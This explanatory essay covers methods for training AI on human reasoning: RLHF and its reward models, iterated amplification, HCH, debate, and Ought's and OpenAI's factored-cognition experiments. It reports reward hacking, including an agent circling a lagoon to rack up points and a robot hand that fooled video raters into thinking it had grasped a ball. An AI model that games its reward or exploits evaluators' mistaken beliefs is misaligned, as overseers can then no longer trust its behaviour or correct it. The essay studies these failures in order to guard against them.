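# Training AI on human reasoning instead of labels: iterated amplification and debate

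## What a human judgment tells a learning system

Iterated amplification and debate, both from 2018, are methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even check, without help. In iterated amplification, a person works through a hard question with help from copies of the model being trained, and the model learns to predict the resulting answers. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and each is rewarded for convincing the judge. The procedures have little in common, but both get their training signal from people reasoning their way to a conclusion, whereas more common methods ask people to rate finished answers. The case for replacing ratings starts with what a learning system can conclude from a rating.

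In supervised learning, people supply inputs with the correct outputs, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until it reproduces those outputs and, ideally, gives good ones for new inputs. This requires someone who can produce the correct outputs. Reinforcement learning requires only a numerical score, called the reward. The program tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. For a task like "write a helpful reply", nobody knows how to write the score as a formula, so engineers get it from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs. A second model, called the reward model, learns to score outputs in a way that predicts those comparisons, and engineers train the main system to produce outputs that score well.

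In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such comparisons to train Atari players and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours. The method needs so little human time because a reward model replaces the person almost everywhere, but this also means that nearly everything the system does is scored by extrapolating from a few judgments.

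Extrapolations go wrong, and training pushes a system towards the cases where they do. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the stand-in reward and badly by the standard people had in mind. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, remarks that people tend to know it when they see it, and ties the definition to a range of familiar behaviour. The problem arises when pursuing the reward takes the system outside that range. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A text generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature. On the common outputs the reward looks fine, since the better one also scores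 higher. But if the rare output exceeds the best one by more than 0.75 on the spurious feature, it gets the highest reward, and optimisation makes it more likely.

In that example somebody knows the true acceptabilities, but nobody does in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisors cannot do or check unaided. Amanda Askell's slides for the talk *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) place the difficulty at the point where AI passes human level, because its behaviour may then be too complex for people to judge or perform, and their ratings stop being a reliable training signal.

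### The boat race

Feedback semantics is the rule a learning system uses to infer what a person wants from what they say or do. Every system that learns from people has such a rule, if only by default, and the default can be a poor one. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

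Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a 2019 sequence of posts called *Value Learning* that a reward function is itself a piece of human feedback. On his account, the fault lies in how the system uses that feedback rather than in the engineers' choice of reward. The system treats the formula as specifying the right behaviour in every possible environment. Hardly anyone who writes a reward function believes that it does, because they had certain situations in mind and checked that the formula worked in those.

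Suppose the engineers had tried their reward on a course where chasing points does win the race, unlike the actual course, which had its lagoon from the beginning. On this hypothetical course, "maximize score" and "win the race" produce the same driving. The fact that the engineers wrote down "maximize score" is no evidence against "win the race" as their intended goal.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this thought into a calculation. They assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standard, in the training environment. In symbols:

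P(written reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the average true value of what a system would do in the training environment if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good the person is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule inverts the formula, so the true reward can be inferred from the written one. In the boat race, both candidates give the same V, and if they were equally probable beforehand, they stay equally probable.

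On a new course with a lagoon, the candidate rewards "maximize score" and "win the race" favor different plans. The system could ask which one was intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it plan for the worst case. It samples rewards from those it considers probable and picks the plan whose lowest value among them is highest. If a finishing run is worth 1 under either candidate, circling in the lagoon is worth about 1.2 under "maximize score" and 0 under "win the race". The lowest value is 0 for circling and 1 for finishing, so the boat finishes.

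Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their experiments in a grid world named Lavaland. A simulated designer specified a reward with dirt and grass in mind but not lava, which then covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that inferred the true reward and planned cautiously avoided the lava far better than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no sensor reading that meant "lava". It did worse when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into the familiar types. As they point out, a robot that avoids whatever the designer did not foresee will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Their formula also allows the designer only one simple pattern of error, and they leave systematic mistakes and tests with real people to later work.

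### From choices to values

People seldom write reward functions. Mostly they choose, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how far that description stretches: a demonstration, a comparison, a push that corrects a robot's arm and a press of the off switch can all count as choices, often implicit ones, that a person makes in approximate accordance with a reward. The default model of such choices is the Boltzmann rule. For two options it reads

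P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · gap))

where the gap is the value of A to the person minus the value of B, and β is the "rationality parameter". If the gap is zero, the person picks A half the time. At β = 1 a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A larger β makes the person more consistent, β = 0 makes the choice a coin toss whatever the options are worth, and a negative β describes somebody who tends to pick the worse option.

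A learning system has to apply the rule in reverse, using how often people choose A to calculate the gap, which is ln(P(A)/(1 − P(A))) divided by β. If people choose A 73% of the time, the logarithm is about 1, so the estimated gap is about 1/β and its size depends on the assumed value of β.

| Assumed β | Inferred gap | Option with the higher inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | A |
| 1 | 1 | A |
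| −1 | −1 | B |

Each row reproduces the 73% exactly, so more choices between A and B cannot distinguish them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows more generally that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the reward. The paper also derives the Boltzmann rule from a few axioms, the main one being that a person's relative preference between two options should not depend on the other options available. The derivation needs at least three options. With two, as in the comparisons typical of RLHF, any increasing function of the gap would satisfy that axiom, so even the shape of the curve is a convention.

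The difference between β = 2 and β = 1 is harmless by itself, because halving every value doesn't change the ranking. Problems start when β varies. If careful raters have β = 2 on one question and hurried raters have β = 0.5 on another, a 73% majority means a gap of 0.5 on the first and 2 on the second, but a system that assumes a single β will treat the two as equally important. The last row of the table is worse because the ranking reverses.

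When most people make the same mistake on a particular question, a system that learns from their choices can infer that they want the wrong answer. The best-known case is the Linda problem, the opening example in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026). People read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice, and say which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the latter, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 73% choose it, a system with β = 1 concludes that people value the wrong answer more, by a gap of 1. Polling 10,000 people instead of 100 would cut the sampling error tenfold, but the conclusion would still be wrong. The rule allows for random mistakes, which average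 out, but not for a mistake that most people make in the same direction. Shah explained in a 2020 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, that a Boltzmann model could keep the person's true values only by treating the choice as a coin that came up tails every time the person met the situation, so it will instead infer that the person wanted the bad option.

Horter and colleagues used simulated labels to measure how much harm this can do. (A label is a person's verdict on a finished answer, such as a rating or a choice between two answers.) They took about 29,000 test cases built to elicit cognitive biases and made three of every four labels favour the biased answer. A small language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training and 1.8% of the time after training against a reward model with a fixed β. The trained model was wrong more often than the labels were,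 presumably because optimisation pushes it towards the higher-scoring answer every time instead of matching the proportions in the labels.

They then let β differ from one comparison to the next, lowering it towards zero wherever another language model estimated that the chosen answer probably showed a bias. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. This large improvement came from the other model's estimates, which were calibrated on twenty annotated examples per type of bias, rather than from the labels. Where those estimates were more than 85% accurate, the gain over fixed-β training exceeded 80 percentage points; where they were near chance, the gain was at most one point.

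### What behaviour cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can reveal both people's biases and their values. They assume the observer knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer must split the policy into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. A reward and planner fit if applying the planner to the reward yields the policy.

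Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses the planner that ignores its reward and always outputs the observed policy. So behaviour by itself rules out no reward. Other researchers had already shown how large the resulting loss could be. Whatever the observer's system goes on to do, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward.

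Favouring simple explanations, the standard way around theorems of this kind, surprisingly fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation could be. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that she wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing. A third is that she wants to do anything but that and always fails. Worse, every sensible pair has a mirror image in which the reward and the planner both change sign, as in the β = −1 row of the table, but for a whole life's behaviour. The mirror image fits equally well, and its program is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

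Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about mirror images, assuming a programming language that can express negation in little code. They conjecture that sensible pairs are longer than the absurd ones, arguing informally from the intricacy of human biases and from the way judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. Even without the conjecture, the mirror images are a serious problem, because a preference for simplicity is not much use if it cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

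The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. People judge one another's motives and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

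Shah had encountered the same problem in experiments. He and three colleagues trained a neural network to learn a simulated person's planner and reward together. He told AXRP that, without further assumptions, optimising the learned reward earned about zero on average, no better than optimising a random reward. The method worked reasonably well once the researchers added something beyond the person's behaviour, either the true rewards for half of the tasks or a planner that started out optimal and only then adapted to the person's actions.

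### What the evaluator thought she saw

A rater with sensible values and good reasoning can also mislead the system if she is mistaken about what it did. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it good marks when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator believes happened, so that the system applies her marks to the behaviour she thought she saw. In this formalism, a person sees the world in terms of features, and her feedback is the sum, over all features, of how strongly she believes each one is present multiplied by how much she values it.

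An evaluator might judge videos by two features, "ball grasped" and "hand near ball", and give the misleading video a 1. If the system knows that she believed both features were present, it learns that their values add up to 1, but not how much each contributes. A hovering hand might still be worth the full 1. If she then gives a 0 to another video, in which she correctly believes that the hand is near the ball but empty, the system can infer that nearness is worth 0 to her and grasping is worth 1. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs, taken over everything she observes, linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur.

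Lang and Forré concede that nobody has a list of any real person's features, so they don't require an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A belief model "covers" the true one if it can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the true one allows, and a covering model that leaves no ambiguity of its own can replace the true one in the inference. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models. The work is theory with toy examples, and its promise depends on whether somebody can build a model that covers evaluators' beliefs, which is still an assumption about people that has to hold.

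### Asking about the argument

All of these proposals keep the person's input the same and improve the formula that interprets it. Another possibility is to ask the person for different input. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) compare two questions: "Do you prefer A or B?" and "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" They suggest that direct questions like the first may get less accurate answers. People answer them mostly by fast, heuristic judgment. They often lack the knowledge (deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice can require both medicine and law), and some problems, such as designing the best transit system, need more thinking than one person can do. Irving and Askell hold that such questions still have a right answer, which is the one the person would give if her biases were pointed out and she had all the world's knowledge and unlimited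 time to think. Philosophers call this condition reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell admit it is unclear whether the notion is well defined for real people.

The Linda problem shows the difference between the questions. Argument S could simply be that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Someone who follows it has a reason to change her answer, and her answer after hearing it carries information that her first one did not. Whether people follow good arguments like this and resist bad ones is an empirical question, which is why Irving and Askell called for social scientists.

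A person can supply at least three things. The first is a verdict on an answer, such as the judgment that one reply is better than another, which is the label used in ordinary RLHF. Inferring anything about the person's values from this verdict requires a rule that connects the two, such as Boltzmann's. The second is a step in producing an answer. For example, a person deciding whether a city needs a tram line might ask how many people travel the route and what the line would cost, and then combine the replies. Iterated amplification trains on work of this kind. The third is a verdict on an argument, which the judge in a debate gives by hearing both sides and deciding which made the better case.

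Shah argued in 2019 that training on human reasoning may remove the need for a theory of feedback.

1. A system with a dedicated algorithm for handling explicit feedback must attach some meaning to that feedback. Written rewards, demonstrations and comparisons all require an assumption about how they relate to what the person wants.
2. Whatever assumption researchers write down will be wrong somewhere. Shah reports this as a major argument against trying to infer a person's one true utility function (a complete numerical account of what she values), though he finds it plausible that a good enough assumption would recover some of her values.
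3. People already interpret one another's words and actions. A sufficiently powerful system for imitating people would therefore pick up the ability to work out what somebody wants, simply because people have it, and would need no explicit assumption about what feedback means.
4. Iterated amplification and debate likewise learn how people reason.
5. So both methods inherit the meaning of feedback from people, and the problem of choosing an interpretation does not arise for them.

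Shah first says that such methods may not face the problem, and a little later says flatly that they don't. Either way, he concedes that the people who provide the input still have to provide the right thing, and he thinks it is probably still worthwhile to train them to do so. In debate, the judge is supposed to decide which system gave the most true and useful information. The debaters' incentives depend on the judge's actual decisions, so a judge who goes by fluency or confidence will reward those qualities. Shah calls it crucial that judges apply the proper criterion.

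## Iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks (2018)

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for training models on tasks that are too big for a person to do well or to grade. Choosing between two designs for a city's transit system is one such task. The city can ask its planners, who may be wrong, or build one design and see how it does over ten years, and neither option gives a learning system much to learn from. Iterated amplification instead builds the training signal from smaller pieces that a person can handle. The person answers questions with the model's help, and the model learns to predict those answers. This makes the model a better helper, so the person's next answers improve and give the model more to learn from.

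Iterated amplification requires a person who can divide a task into smaller pieces and do the smallest ones. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), uses the example of defending a computer network. Someone who couldn't supervise the whole job can still divide it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how these might interact. They can also decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

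### The training loop

The composite system Amplify^H(X) consists of the person, H, working with several copies of the model, X. H reads a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help answer it. An independent copy of X answers the subquestion, and H uses that answer to choose the next one, which goes to another copy. After a fixed number of rounds, H answers Q. Unlike debaters, the copies are not assigned a side to defend.

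X needs millions of these answers, far more than a person could give. So a second model, the human predictor H′, learns to play H's part. It only has to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what H would conclude from the replies, and Christiano and colleagues expected this to take much less data than learning the whole task. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system stores the full transcripts, with every subquestion, reply and final answer.
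2. H′ learns to predict H's entries in those transcripts, meaning the subquestions and the final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. This time the system keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. X learns to predict the final answer from the question.

The first process has to continue throughout training because H responds to X's answers, which keep changing. If H′ were trained only on early transcripts, it would learn how H responds to nonsense but not to good answers.

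X starts out answering at random, so its help is useless. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to those questions to answer slightly harder ones. Amplify^H(X) remains slightly better than X at answering questions, and X keeps learning to imitate it.

### One question by hand

One of the five test tasks is small enough to follow on paper. A permutation σ of 64 items sends each item to an item, never two to the same one, and σ^13(5) is where item 5 ends up after 13 applications. Suppose the chain that starts at 5 runs

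5 → 12 → 40 → 3 → 27 → 58 → 9 → 31 → 16 → 44 → 2 → 61 → 20 → 35

so that the correct answer is 35. H can look up a single step of the chain and always gets the right result. For anything longer, H has to ask X. The rule H follows is

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))  and  σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, H asks X for σ^6(5) and gets 9, asks X for σ^6(9) and gets 20, and then looks up σ(20), which is 35. From this one transcript H′ gets four things to predict:

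| The transcript so far | H's next move |
|---|---|
| What is σ^13(5)? | Ask X for σ^6(5) |
| … X answers 9 | Ask X for σ^6(9) |
| … X answers 20 | Look up σ(20) |
| … the lookup gives 35 | Answer 35 |

H′ isn't given the permutation and doesn't need it, because these steps are the same for every permutation. Writing the exponents in binary makes the rule even simpler. 13 is 1101 and 6 is 110, so H can halve an exponent, rounding down, by deleting its last digit. If that digit is 1, H has to add a lookup at the end.

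X, by contrast, receives the whole permutation, the question "What is σ^13(5)?" and the target 35. That training example doesn't include the intermediate results, 9 and 20. X also trains on σ^6(5) as a separate question, because Christiano and colleagues chose the mix of exponents so that every likely subquestion would also appear as a training question. They note that on a real task somebody would have to design such a mix. A model trained only on the questions people care about might be useless for answering H's subquestions.

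X learns squares and cubes first, because H can find them by lookups alone. H can then use X's answers to work out exponents 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and eventually everything up to 63. Errors on small exponents also lead to errors on larger ones. If X answers questions about σ^6 correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, both of the replies H needs for σ^13 will be correct only about 90% of the time. In the experiment, the composite system's accuracy at each level was slightly below X's accuracy one level down, and X was slightly less accurate than the composite system it was imitating.

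AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself, improved through a similar loop. A search that uses the current network finds better moves than the network does alone, and the network learns to predict the search's results. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas amplification has no such outside check. A good answer is defined only implicitly, by how H splits questions and combines the replies.

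If H forgot the extra step for odd exponents and always used σ^k(σ^k(x)), σ^3 would come out as σ^2 and σ^6 as σ^4. X would learn that σ^13(5) is 16, which is actually σ^8(5). Training would run as smoothly as before, since H′ could still predict H perfectly and X the combined answers. Only someone who knew what σ^13 was supposed to mean could detect the error.

### Results with a program in place of the person

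Christiano and colleagues trained a separate model, X, on each of five tasks. Each X was a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The researchers compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning from the correct answers.

| Task | What X has to find | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of a permutation | 7,000 |
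| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions, many of which refer to earlier variables | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-bit strings that match a pattern with blanks | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the tree that contains a given point, in a forest of 64 points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |

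Amplification solved the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with supervised learning. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, too many for an expert to supply, whereas amplification needed at most 24,000 queries to H. X still trained on at least as many examples as in supervised learning, but H′ and earlier versions of X generated the answers. Generating each answer took between three and ten calls to both models, but X trained on it about ten times, so amplification used about twice the computation per question.

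Christiano and colleagues wrote H by hand as a program with a decomposition rule for each task. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy and to train the comparison models. They increased the problem size from 8 to 64 without using correct answers, raising it whenever X could predict 85% of the combined answers. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can learn reliably from a target that shifts as the model changes, without any correct answers from outside the training loop. This could easily have failed, because early mistakes could feed back into later targets. The researchers used a slowly updated average of recent versions of X to answer the subquestions, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable.

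Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment provides no evidence about people. It leaves open whether people can split up interesting questions and, if they can, whether a model could learn to imitate them. Their reasons for optimism are informal. The copies of X needn't work together efficiently, because ten copies that do 10% better than one still give X something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and H doesn't have to manage rivalries or office politics among them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats it as an open question which tasks can usefully be split.

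### HCH

If every prediction in the loop were perfect, X would give exactly the answers that H gives with X's help:

X = Amplify^H(X)

A system that satisfies this equation answers like a person who can consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this imaginary system HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, he described it as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

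One reader of the post asked what a finite version could do, with ten levels of people who each have one day to think and can pass on ten questions. Together they would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least in a somewhat strengthened version of the model, and conceded that most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. The total hours don't settle their disagreement, which is about whether many people with a day each can reach an understanding that takes one person years.

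Another reader wondered how the tree ever ends, since nobody does any work if everyone passes the question on unchanged. A third suggested that each person answer whatever she can and split only the rest. The permutation task works this way. Every subquestion has a smaller exponent, so the chain of questions stops at single lookups and the equation above has exactly one solution.

In the shortest-path task, unlike the others, H asks X the same question H is trying to answer, which is to find the first point on the path from x to y. H then gets a second candidate, which half the time is a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever candidate X reports as closer to y. A literal tree of people following this procedure would never finish, but it works for training because each pass can improve on X's previous guess.

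When a question can lead back to itself, though, the equation may have several solutions, and some could be bad. The reader who had asked about the finite tree imagined an answer so persuasive that whoever reads it gives the same answer, which would satisfy the equation. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined in such cases and said that somebody would have to rule out a bad solution.

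Any real system has to replace the perfect copies with a model's predictions. Christiano suspected that a system built this way would be less capable than the underlying predictor. He also thought that a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests. He wasn't sure that even a prudent person could make it both capable and likely to reflect her interests.

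### Doing without a theory of mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behavior to infer the reward she is pursuing. In principle, it could also handle tasks that are too hard for her by working out what she would prefer if she had fewer cognitive limitations. Christiano and colleagues object that this requires an accurate model of human thinking, and that such a model would be extremely complex and, in line with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, impossible to identify from any amount of data.

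In an earlier post that Shah included in his *Value Learning* sequence, Christiano explained why making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual remedy, would not help. A perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate her, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, a system needs to know which parts of her behaviour to discard, and it can't learn that by predicting her more accurately.

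Amplification can use the ordinary standard of accuracy for H′, since anyone can compare the subquestion H′ predicts with the one H asks. The composite system does better than H because it does far more work than H could do alone, so amplification doesn't require identifying which of H's moves were mistakes.

H′ also copies H's mistakes. If H compares transit designs without asking about maintenance, an accurate H′ will leave maintenance out too, however many copies of X are available to estimate it. Extra help from X corrects only the errors that H thinks to check. A person given the Linda problem, for example, may or may not ask the subquestion that exposes the error.

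H's values influence X's training in the same way. To combine a reply about a design's cost with another about its usefulness, H has to decide how to weigh one against the other and which risks are acceptable. Nobody writes these judgments down, so X can learn them only from the resulting answers. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn them along with everything else.

### What X learns

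The third process discards H's steps before passing anything to X. Christiano and colleagues expected that the method X learned would generally not mirror the decomposition, and they considered this an advantage. Many problems can be split into parts, but solving the parts separately is often much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. For example, H's rule for permutations, when followed down to single lookups, takes 13 lookups to find σ^13(5), the same number as following the chain one step at a time.

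X could reach 35 in other ways. It might compute σ^8, σ^4 and σ and apply them in turn. In a permutation where 5 returns to itself after four steps, it might reduce 13 steps to one. A correct answer gets the same training score whatever the method, and we can't tell from the published accuracies which method X used.

Later experiments on similar tasks suggest that a network's method can differ from the procedure behind its training data. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow long sequences of permutations, then examined how the models worked internally. The models had to report the arrangement of the objects after every permutation, so the training data spelled out the step-by-step solution. But Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models went through the steps in order. Some combined neighbouring permutations into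 pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then computed the rest of the answer. This second type generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Sometimes models that differed only in the order they had seen the data learned different methods.

X's method matters most when the questions change. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, taught small transformers tasks such as adding as many as 25 numbers on a dial that wraps around to zero. The models first learned to write out every running total, and then the researchers removed the totals from the training data a few at a time. Many of the models could then give the final answer directly when the inputs resembled those in training, but on a different mix of numbers they failed much more often than models that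 still wrote out every total. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, had already found shortcuts that failed in the same way.

None of these experiments used amplification, and X's task is harder in one respect because its training examples never contain the intermediate steps. The combined answers keep correcting X on questions like those in training, but nothing corrects it on unfamiliar questions, where its answers may differ from H's.

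"Learning human reasoning" therefore describes H′ better than it describes X. H′ learns what H asks next and what H concludes from the replies, while X learns the answers this process produces. If training goes well, X answers a question of a familiar type as H would have answered it with help, including any values and mistakes that went into H's answer. Shah's premise that amplification learns how people reason holds for X only in the weaker sense that X learns to reach the same conclusions, whether or not it reaches them the same way.

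In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu writes that no model trained along the way thinks like an HCH tree. Zhu also writes that people should expect the finished assistant to reason in ways they would approve of, but not to reason as they do or reach the conclusions they would reach.

Imitation can't guarantee that, and Christiano's wider plan didn't rely on it to. Under the plan, the model also has to explain its actions in as much detail as an overseer wants. The overseer, with help from earlier models, thoroughly examines a random sample of the explanations and heavily penalises any reasoning that looks subversive. This only works if the explanations match what happens inside the model. One major open problem Zhu lists is getting a model to describe its own thinking comprehensibly.

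## People splitting questions into parts: Ought's experiments and book summaries

In the 2018 amplification experiment, a program split every question using a hand-written rule. When a person replaces the program, the method works only if people can split hard questions, answer one part without seeing the whole, and combine the results. Researchers call the study of whether people can do this *factored cognition*. If people can't do it, a model that imitates them has little useful to learn. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran some of the early experiments with people in every role and no machine learning. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the goal was to learn whether amplification, debate and similar methods can work.

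### Ten minutes per programmer

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles by passing unfinished work to strangers. Each player had ten minutes with a code editor and a shared document for notes. The next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the code and notes. The puzzles came from the website Project Euler and needed some mathematical insight as well as a working program. One was to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

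The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one person working alone could have finished many of the puzzles in that time. Goldhaber and Evans warn that the comparison with a single person is rough. The volunteers had no practice at working this way, and only 25 of the puzzles got more than five turns. One puzzle counted as unsolved ended with an answer off by a hundred-millionth.

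The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one of them introduced a one-line bug that set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and no one had fixed it by the end. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand both the puzzle and the code well enough to find it. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. That participant got furthest when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Anyone who can program can do that without knowing what the primes are for, but debugging a long program is much harder to hand over in this way.

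Relay players had little time, but they could all read the original puzzle. In an amplification tree, someone answering a subquestion may not know the main question.

### One step of an argument

Ought's next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), restricted what judges could see. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they could judge true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to assume that the subclaims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every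 step of its argument passed.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, Ought's procedure accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of those were true, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. With one-level arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, 9 of the 11 accepted claims were true, so the experiment didn't establish that the extra level helped.

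These figures also make the method look better than it is. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the outcome depended on how Ought combined their estimates. For the two-level result, Ought took roughly the lowest estimate for each step and rejected the claim if that estimate fell below 23%. Ought chose this rule after seeing the data, and it gave 69% accuracy. Taking the median estimate with a cutoff of 75% gave 55% accuracy, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Ought's staff also wrote the claims, with instructions to pick ones that suited two-level arguments.

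The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the full review; it mentioned, for instance, that one of them had finished college. As Ought describes the pattern, a claim can be more than 60% likely given the quotation and less than 10% likely given the full text, and there may be no 200-character excerpt that would correct the impression.

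Another argument claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations and there was nothing to quote. Ought examined its errors under a more moderate cutoff and found that overlooked gaps of this kind had contributed to eight of the nine false claims that got through.

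Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations, simplifying the steps and building larger trees. The first two would probably help, but larger trees have more steps, and each additional step is another place where a good argument can fail.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried splitting on a much larger scale. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. Christiano, who had proposed amplification, helped manage the project. People needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Each of the small tasks that replaced this work took them less than a fiftieth of that time.

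A simple program cut a typical book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. People trained the model one small task at a time, by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two of the model's summaries.

So nobody in this experiment decided how to split the books. People supplied labels, as in ordinary RLHF, but for short texts instead of long ones. The reward model learned to predict the log odds that a person would prefer one summary to another, which is the Boltzmann rule again. Splitting the books made the ratings much cheaper to collect and easier to give, but the system still relied on an explicit rule for what a rating means.

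Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model did significantly worse than people. It often mixed up characters, and its summaries tended to read like lists of events. The six non-fiction books were all among the eleven with the highest ratings.

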